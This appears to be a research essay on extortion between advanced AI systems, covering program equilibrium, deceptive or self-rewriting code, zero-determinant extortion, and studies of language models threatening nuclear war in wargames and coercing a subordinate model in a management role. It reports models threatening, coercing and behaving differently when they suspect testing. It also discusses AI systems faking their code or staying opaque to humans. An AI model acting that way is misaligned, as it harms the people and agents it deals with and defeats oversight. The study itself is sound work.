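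A program can run another program without understanding it, but two programs that each start by running the other will never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a way around this for the prisoner's dilemma. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If the opponent works the same way, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. With a 1% probability, reaching a decision takes 100 runs on average, which could require a lot of computation if each run simulates an entire advanced AI system.

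Cooper and colleagues extended this method to more players and more kinds of games. Simulation can support any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its threat point if all the programs can draw on the same random numbers, but without them it cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

A threatener that has the target's code may still not know what the target will do. Soares and Fallenstein note that a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing the program's output, a condition called logical uncertainty. If the target thinks for a year before it answers, the threatener may be unable to predict the answer without doing a comparable amount of computing. Flat refusal has the advantage of being easier to predict, because a rule such as "refuse every demand" takes almost no computing to follow. But the threatener would have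 to check that nothing else in the target's code could override the rule.

### Why the better predictor can lose

When only one side can read the other, the side that can read may do worse. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game that Vladimir Slepnev devised in 2011. A human and an AI system each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The AI follows an updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about the AI except that it is a very powerful predictor, and reasons that it will foresee whatever number the human writes and settle for the remainder. So the human writes 9, and the AI foresees this and writes 1.

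*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes the same effect in extortion. The weaker predictor can make commitments that the stronger one can verify, which amounts to moving first. The stronger predictor cannot do this because the weaker one cannot see its commitments. An advanced AI system might be in the stronger predictor's position with humans if it could predict them perfectly while remaining opaque to them.

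One-sided code reading can favour either system in the two-system example. If only the target can read the other side's code, the threatener can commit to war, and the target will see this and hand over 30 units. If only the threatener can read the other side's code, the target can commit to refusing, and the threatener will see this and make no threat. A target therefore gains more from being readable than from being able to read, provided the threatener reads the target's code before committing.

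A related puzzle, called "agent simulates predictor", is based on Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one, which contains $1,000. Suppose the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it. The agent works out what the predictor has already decided, concludes that the closed box's contents are settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by reasoning about such agents in general, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, but would have received $1,000,000 if it were the kind of agent that predictably leaves the second box.

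Researchers disagree about whether an agent that can predict its Newcomb predictor is mistaken to take both boxes. In the discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one participant observed that in two formal versions of the puzzle, the agent doesn't know that the predictor's reasoning is consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that the agent choose its policy using its beliefs from an early stage of its reasoning, when it does not yet know what the predictor will do and can still treat the prediction as depending on its policy. The post also calls this approach "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight.

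A target could likewise decide to refuse before it simulates the threatener. But a threatener that settled its own policy just as early would not adapt either, so this leads back to the commitment race.

### Faked and swapped code

In the cases so far, each system has read the other's real code. Duclaux and colleagues also model partial transparency, where each program receives only a probability for each program its opponent might be running. A threatener could then make its demand whenever the programs that would yield have a combined probability of more than 2/3.

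In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. A theorem from the same work covers players who can deceive each other, in the sense that each can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. The outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomises between programs are then exactly those of the ordinary game, where no one reads any code, so cooperation disappears in the prisoner's dilemma.

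In the extortion game, peace and tribute both remain Nash equilibria, but the threat behind the tribute may be empty. If the threatener could be running different code from the code it shows, its instruction to fight after a refusal is no more credible than an announcement, and the threatener would need some other commitment device that the target can inspect. The target's policy of refusing also loses its deterrent effect, because the threatener would see the same code whether or not the target was going to yield.

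Testing has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player who observes a program's behaviour only on certain test inputs learns nothing about its behaviour on others. A threatener might obtain a copy of the target and send it mock demands, but the answers would be informative only if the copy could not tell mock demands from real ones.

Yielders have a reason to pose as refusers, since a yielder that succeeds avoids the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that each side wants to appear firm whatever its real policy is, so the other should consider only the strength of the evidence. If yielders can easily imitate refusers, threateners will stop believing that anyone is a refuser, and real refusers will lose their protection from demands.

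Genuine code can also change after the inspection. A target could show the threatener a program that refuses, then rewrite itself to yield if a demand came anyway. If the plan worked, the target would escape selective threateners and lose only 30 units to stubborn ones. But a threatener that expected the rewrite would ignore the program it was shown, so to deter it the target would have to show that it will still refuse later, which is harder than showing that it would refuse today. A target that follows functional decision theory (FDT) would have no reason to make this change, but the threatener would have to verify from the code that the target follows FDT. In Retro Blackmail the timing is reversed, because the prediction rests on code older than any rewrite.

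### Signals that take years

Distance slows verification between systems. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a form of disarmament in which two players take turns giving up options until only good outcomes remain. Each player has to verify the other's latest step before taking its own next one, and the steps have to be arranged so that neither player ever gains by stopping. If two systems are 10 light-years apart, news of each step takes at least 10 years to arrive, so 20 alternating steps would take about 200 years.

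Any reading of the other system is also out of date. At 10 light-years, the threatener sees the target as it was 10 years ago, and its demand takes at least another 10 years to arrive. If the target has a 1% chance of changing its policy each year, the chance that it has not changed over those 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 100 light-years, the interval is 200 years and the chance is about 13%. A target that wants distant threateners to take its refusal into account therefore has a reason to make its policy very hard to change.

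The threatener has the same difficulty, since the target cannot know whether a system that was ready for war when it sent its demand is still ready. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that commitment is hard to demonstrate when a threat can be carried out only in the distant future. The threatener cannot, for instance, prove it is serious by carrying out part of the threat immediately. Long distances thus weaken both the threat and the refusal meant to deter it.

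### How accurate the reading has to be

Faked code, logical uncertainty and old information all make it more likely that the threatener will misread its target. Let e be the probability that it mistakes a refuser for a yielder. Assume that it makes its demand whenever it reads "yielder", always fights after a refusal, and leaves alone any target it reads as a refuser. A refuser then loses 60 units with probability e and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is

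e × 60 + (1 − e) × 0 = 60e.

A system that always yields, and that the threatener always recognises as such, loses 30. Refusing is better if 60e < 30, so e must be below 1/2, the same limit as in the discussion of mechanical blackmail.

The limit is tighter if the threatener can also mistake a yielder for a refuser. If it makes both mistakes equally often, a yielder loses 30(1 − e) on average, and refusing is better only if e is below 1/3. A smaller demand also tightens the limit. If the threatener always recognised yielders and demanded 3 units, refusing would be better only if e were below 1/20. But a threatener with 60 units at stake would have to be more than 95% sure of payment before it risked a war for 3 units.

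The weakest assumption is that the threatener acts on its reading of the target. Suppose half of all targets yield and the threatener misreads yielders and non-yielders alike with probability e. A target that it reads as a yielder is then one with probability 1 − e. The threatener needs this probability to be above 2/3, so it will act on the reading only if e is below 1/3. The table gives results for other populations, for error rates below 1/2.

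| Share of targets that yield | Threatener acts on its reading if e is below | If e is higher, it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | Nobody |
| 50% | 0.33 | Nobody |
| 90% | 0.18 | Everybody |

A refuser's safety depends on how many other targets yield. If 90% of targets yield and the threatener misreads one in five, it will threaten even the targets it reads as refusers, because most of those are yielders too. A refuser then loses 60 units every time. If only 10% yield, the same threatener threatens nobody, and the few yielders are spared because most targets refuse.

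If two systems have never met any others, the threatener has not been able to observe what share of systems yield to threats. It would have to guess that share from theory, and different theories of rational choice imply very different shares.

### Threats without contact

Some systems may be too far apart ever to exchange a message but could still try to model each other, as the two superintelligences in Alexander's story do before they meet. Such systems cannot fight a war, so a threat between them would have to involve something the target cares about wherever it happens.

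Suppose the target wants no suffering anywhere. A distant threatener could adopt a policy of creating suffering in its own region unless the target devotes 30 units to what the threatener values. The target would learn of this policy only by inferring that such a system would have it, and the threatener would learn of the target's response only by modelling the target.

Suppose a threatener demands 30 units and threatens suffering that the target considers as bad as losing 60. Paying is worthwhile only if it makes the suffering less likely by more than 50 percentage points. To be that confident, the target would have to know that the threatener exists, what it wants, and that it can predict accurately enough whether the target will pay or refuse. A target that has never observed the threatener is unlikely to know any of this in enough detail. The target can also imagine threateners with opposite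 demands, so a payment that satisfied one might provoke another.

The result on undetectable changes supports the same conclusion. If neither side can observe anything about the other's program, both are in effect playing the ordinary game. A threatener that must use resources to create the suffering would then gain nothing by creating it.

One counterargument is that a threatener may not need detailed knowledge. The human in Slepnev's game won $9 while knowing almost nothing about the AI, and a threatener might rely on a general idea of how intelligent systems decide. A large number of threateners could also make up for a small chance of influencing each one. If 1,000 distant systems had the same policy and a single payment would satisfy them all, paying would be worthwhile if it reduced each system's probability of causing the suffering by more than 0.05 percentage points.

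If a threatener can model the target well enough to predict whether it would give in, it has no reason to adopt a policy of threatening a target that would refuse. If its model is too crude to predict this, it will act the same way whatever the target does, and giving in achieves nothing. A threatener might also commit to threats because it believes that targets in general give in. A target that reasons like many others would help make that belief true by giving in. If the target refuses and the threatener has misjudged such targets, no message can reach the threatener to correct the mistake.

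## What learning agents and language models do with threats

Nobody can test the systems in the scenario, but researchers have measured how simpler agents respond to extortion. These agents range from fixed strategies in a repeated game to language models acting as heads of state. The results are relevant to the yield probability, which was mostly assumed in the calculations so far.

### Extortion in a repeated game

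The clearest formal result concerns the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force an unfair split of the gains whatever the other player does. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

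Let s_X be the threatener's average score, s_Y the target's, and P the payoff when both defect. The threatener can enforce

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where χ is a number above 1 that the threatener chooses. With χ = 3, the threatener gains three points over mutual defection for every point the target gains.

The strategy requires memory of only the last round. The table shows one version for χ = 3. The last column is the threatener's gain over P in that round minus three times the target's.

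| Last round | Chance that the threatener cooperates next | Threatener's and target's points | Gain minus 3 × target's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | 3 and 3 | −4 |
| Only the threatener cooperated | 13/26 | 0 and 5 | −13 |
| Only the target cooperated | 7/26 | 5 and 0 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

Over a long game, the threatener must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. It switches to defecting with probability 4/26 after mutual cooperation and 13/26 after the target has exploited it. It switches back with probability 7/26 after it has exploited the target. These probabilities are in the same proportions as the numbers in the last column, so if the two kinds of switch are equally frequent, the last column averages zero, which is the enforced relation. The target's moves change how often each outcome occurs, but the two kinds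 of switch remain equally frequent.

A target that wants more points can get them only by cooperating more, which helps the threatener three times as much.

| How often the target cooperates | Target's average | Threatener's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A target that adapts by keeping any change that raises its own score drifts towards full cooperation. Once the target always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 of every 11 rounds. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that always cooperating is the best reply to an extortioner, and that it gives the extortioner more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation.

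A target that understands the strategy has what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind. They imagine it facing a threatener that has fixed its strategy. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains that the game then becomes an ultimatum, in which the target can accept the poor terms or sabotage the game so that both do badly. If the target always defects, both end up with 1 point per round, which is 0.91 points less for the target and 2.73 less for the threatener than if the target had accepted.

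The formula from the two-system example applies here too. If the two players would otherwise have cooperated for 3 points each, the threatener gains 0.73 points per round from extortion when the target gives in and loses 2 when the target refuses. Extortion is therefore worthwhile only if the target gives in with a probability above 2/2.73, or about 0.73, slightly more than the 2/3 in the two-system example.

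A target can refuse a threat without using functional decision theory (FDT). A causal reasoner can refuse if doing so might lead the threatener to notice that its strategy is failing and change it. If the threatener can no longer change its strategy, a causal reasoner accepts 1.91 points, whereas an FDT target still refuses if the threatener chose that strategy by predicting the target's response.

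### Extortioners among their own kind

Two extortionate players score badly against each other. If both enforce the relation with χ = 3, the only scores that satisfy both equations are 1 for each player, the same as if neither had ever cooperated.

Suppose a large population consists only of such extortioners and players who always cooperate, and everyone meets everyone else equally often. If z is the share of extortioners, they average z + 3.73(1 − z) points, and the cooperators average 1.91z + 3(1 − z). Extortioners do better only while z is below 4/9, because above that they meet each other too often.

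*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) finds that zero-determinant strategies do not last under natural selection and evolve into less coercive ones. Extortioners do better if they can recognise each other and avoid fighting their own kind, but only until other players evolve a way to defeat the recognition.

Two civilisations are more like two separate populations, in which threateners meet only targets. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does particularly well in this case and benefits the population that evolves more slowly. The faster population adapts to the slower one's behaviour, and adapting to an extortioner means giving in. Similarly, when programs could read each other's code, the unresponsive program got the outcome its owner preferred. But an evolving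 population doesn't foresee anything, so the result is weak evidence about a target that can work out where its concessions will lead.

People don't adapt as smoothly as the target in the model. In a laboratory test by Hilbe and colleagues, extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than generous programs, because people cooperated with them only half as often as with the generous ones. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) suggests that those subjects may have had too little time to learn. In its own, longer experiment, extortion earned more than generosity. So a human target may resist at first and give in later, after learning that resistance gains nothing.

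### Agents that shape how others learn

Press and Dyson found their strategy by algebra, but a learning agent can find it by trial and error if its reward depends on how its opponent changes over many games. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues treated each complete game as one step in a longer game. The opponent updated its strategy between games, and the shaping agent was trained to do well over the whole series. It learned to exploit naive learners almost as thoroughly as possible. These learners treat the other player's behaviour as fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent learned extortion of the kind Press and Dyson describe. But when Lu and colleagues trained two shaping agents against each other, both ended up cooperating.

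*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) finds a similar pattern without assigning one agent to learn and the other to shape. It trains sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a wide variety of co-players. An agent cannot know in advance which kind it will face, so it learns to infer this from the moves so far and adapt during the game. This in-context learning doesn't change the network itself, but it exposes the agent to extortion because a co-player can steer how it adapts. When both agents could adapt, each learned to pressure the other, and the mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

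In both studies, extortion gave way to cooperation when each agent could still shape the other's strategy. If one agent had committed to χ = 3 before training began, the other could not have changed that strategy and could only have accepted the terms or sabotaged the game. The result is therefore encouraging for systems that meet while both are still flexible, but much less so for systems that have been through a commitment race.

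The agents also had many rounds to learn what pressure achieves, whereas the two systems in the scenario could fight their war only once. A threatener might practise on simulated targets beforehand, but how much it learned about the real target would depend on how accurate the simulations were.

Training an agent to succeed in repeated games does not always lead to extortion. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a search over strategies that remember the last two rounds. The search found a reciprocal strategy that beat a wide range of others in one-on-one play. When added to a mixed population, it spread and increased cooperation.

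### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The largest body of evidence on how language models use threats of mutual ruin comes from a wargame. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

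On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved simultaneously. The 30 or so actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers or a ranking. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

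Threats seldom worked, and opponents counter-escalated more often than they retreated. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of the models' 285 conditional threats and 25% of their 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and other signalling. The rate fell to 18% when a model actually used tactical weapons or worse.

Even these figures overstate how often threats won concessions. The available actions included eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when losing. The yield probability in these games was therefore zero, if yielding means choosing to make a concession. Models de-escalated only by reducing violence, and the most accommodating action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices (6.9%).

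Even if every de-escalation counts as yielding, the yield probability is 0.27, and at that rate the threat in the two-system example would lose the threatener about 36 units on average (8.1 gained, 43.8 lost). A selective threatener would have stopped making threats, but at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both did in 95% of them. By the measure used earlier for populations of threateners, these models look more stubborn than selective, though they may have misjudged their opponents.

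The rates alone don't establish whether threats caused opponents to de-escalate, because an opponent that de-escalated after a threat might have been about to do so anyway. Payne notes that the few successes came from threateners that had already shown they would follow through.

### A reputation for restraint

Credibility helped a model only if its opponent expected it to cause harm. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" more often than the other models'. But in games without a deadline, it reliably held back, so the others escalated freely. It lost all four of those games against other models, despite having the stronger nuclear arsenal.

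With a deadline, the same model won six of eight games. In one of them, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, which the accident mechanism turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that the model would stop short of nuclear weapons, citing the model's record of not following through.

The chain-store argument predicts something like this. A reputation is valuable only while there are later rounds to use it in, so a record of restraint is weak evidence of how a player will act in the last round. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 reasoned this way. Payne suggests that training to please human raters may have given it a preference for restraint that only imminent defeat could override. He also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of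 other scenario details.

Either way, a threatener who had watched the model behave consistently for eighteen turns would still not have known how it would act when a new condition arose.

The choice of models also made a large difference. The table compares three games that started with the same crisis, in which a state that backed down might lose its allies. On Payne's scale, 125 stands for nuclear signalling, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 850 for the threat of a strategic strike.

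| Players | Highest level reached | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | 125 | 40 turns |

This fits the view that the outcome of a threat depends on how both sides decide as well as on what they stand to lose. However, each row represents only one game. Payne also reports that two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. He takes this as evidence that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 played a different scenario, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the models.

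### Why the models refused

When the language models in Payne's games explained why they would not back down, they usually cited reputation. Claude, for example, wrote that if it gave way, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure works on it. A causal reasoner can accept that argument too, so the refusals are not evidence that language models follow a policy-based decision theory. The argument also does not apply to two systems that meet only once.

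The prompts may also have caused some of the behaviour, so a model that plays a stubborn leader well may be following its brief. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a tool. In another scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted this line as a reason to press its advantage.

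The models also had nothing to lose, because a fictional nuclear war destroys none of their resources and kills none of their makers. Payne suggests the absence of fear as one possible reason the models used nuclear weapons so readily. In an earlier wargame he cites, by Lamparth and colleagues, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

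GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini are also hard to treat as systems of separate origin. Three companies built them, but all three models learned from human writing, and Payne thinks their strategic skills probably come from that writing, including the literature on strategy. When one model signals resolve, the other recognises the move because both have learned the same ideas about it. Systems from separate civilisations would not have learned from the same texts, so they might misunderstand each other more often than these models did.

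### Threats between working agents

Other experiments put models in more ordinary jobs. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* summarises a 2026 study in which one model manages another that refuses to complete a task. Every model tested except Anthropic's escalated to threats.

Models from developers other than Anthropic showed high levels of coercion when the prompt made them managers of the other model instead of its peers. The manager prompt also made models more likely to notice that they were probably being tested (evaluation awareness), so some of the coercion may have come from models that did not believe the situation was real.

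The difference between developers looks less like a stable trait of their models when compared with Payne's games. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or came close to carrying one out, in 64% of its games there. The two experiments tested different versions, but they suggest that a model's role and setting can determine whether it makes threats at all. Whether an AI from another civilisation makes threats might depend just as much on circumstances, in ways its target could not guess.

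Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that coercion in negotiations between peers often won an agent the outcome it wanted, but also often ended with no deal, which largely cancelled the gain. Their paper cites forthcoming work by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, which studies how models reason about the two but not how effectively they can use them. A target has to be able to tell threats from offers if it is to refuse threats and still accept trades.

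A developer can also directly set how a model responds to threats. In the surrogate-goal experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues told the models to always give in to highly effective threats, so the rate at which those models gave in doesn't measure how often they would have done so without the instruction.

### Testing for a decision theory

A more direct approach is to ask models about the cases that divide decision theorists. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and others, 2024) contains questions about situations where someone predicts what an agent will do, or where an agent meets another that reasons the same way. Some questions have an answer that all decision theorists accept, so they test ability. Others ask for the model's view on a point where theorists disagree.

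The models' views differed considerably, and each model's views were fairly consistent across types of question. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory (EDT).

A capable model that takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem won't necessarily refuse extortion. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both recommend that choice, but they disagree about threats.

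| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Mechanical blackmail, once the letter has come | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | Take only the closed box | Pay | Pay |
| FDT | Take only the closed box | Refuse | Refuse |

If a preference for evidential decision theory carried over from a model's answers to its actions, it would not protect the model from blackmail, and in some cases it would make the model easier to exploit than causal reasoning would.

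No single case in the table separates all three theories, but any two cases together do. It would take a case like Retro Blackmail to tell FDT apart from Son-of-CDT, the agent a causal reasoner would rewrite itself to become.

Answers to such questions are imperfect evidence of how a model will act. Newcomb's problem has been in print for more than half a century, and a model that has read the debate can repeat a position without acting on it. Choices in games are better evidence, though harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. It also cites Li and Shirado (2025), who found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less.

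A causal reasoner would defect consistently, but so would an FDT agent that saw no connection between its own choice and the other player's. A sharper test would be to tell the model, truthfully, that its opponent is an exact copy with the same instructions. A causal reasoner would still defect, while an agent that followed EDT or FDT would cooperate. The experimenter would also have to make sure that the model believed the claim and cared about the score.

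### Measuring a target by running it

Anyone who holds a copy of a language model can present it with a demand as many times as they like and count how often it yields. The theory of extortion usually has to assume that a target's chance of yielding can be known. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same demand can get different answers, and a target built this way might yield with a probability between 0 and 1 even if nobody designed it to.

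A threatener may need many trials to estimate how often a target yields. Suppose the target in the two-system example yields 60% of the time, which is below the 2/3 needed to make threats worthwhile. With 20 trials, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the threatener could easily conclude that the rate was above 2/3. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 600 trials. Running that many is easy with a present-day language model, but it might be very hard with a system that thinks for a year before it answers.

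The trials would also have to resemble the real encounter. GPT-5.2 behaved completely differently when it faced a deadline, so a threatener that had tested it only in open-ended games would have badly mispredicted its behavior. Evaluation awareness, as seen in the manager experiment, would make the results even less reliable.
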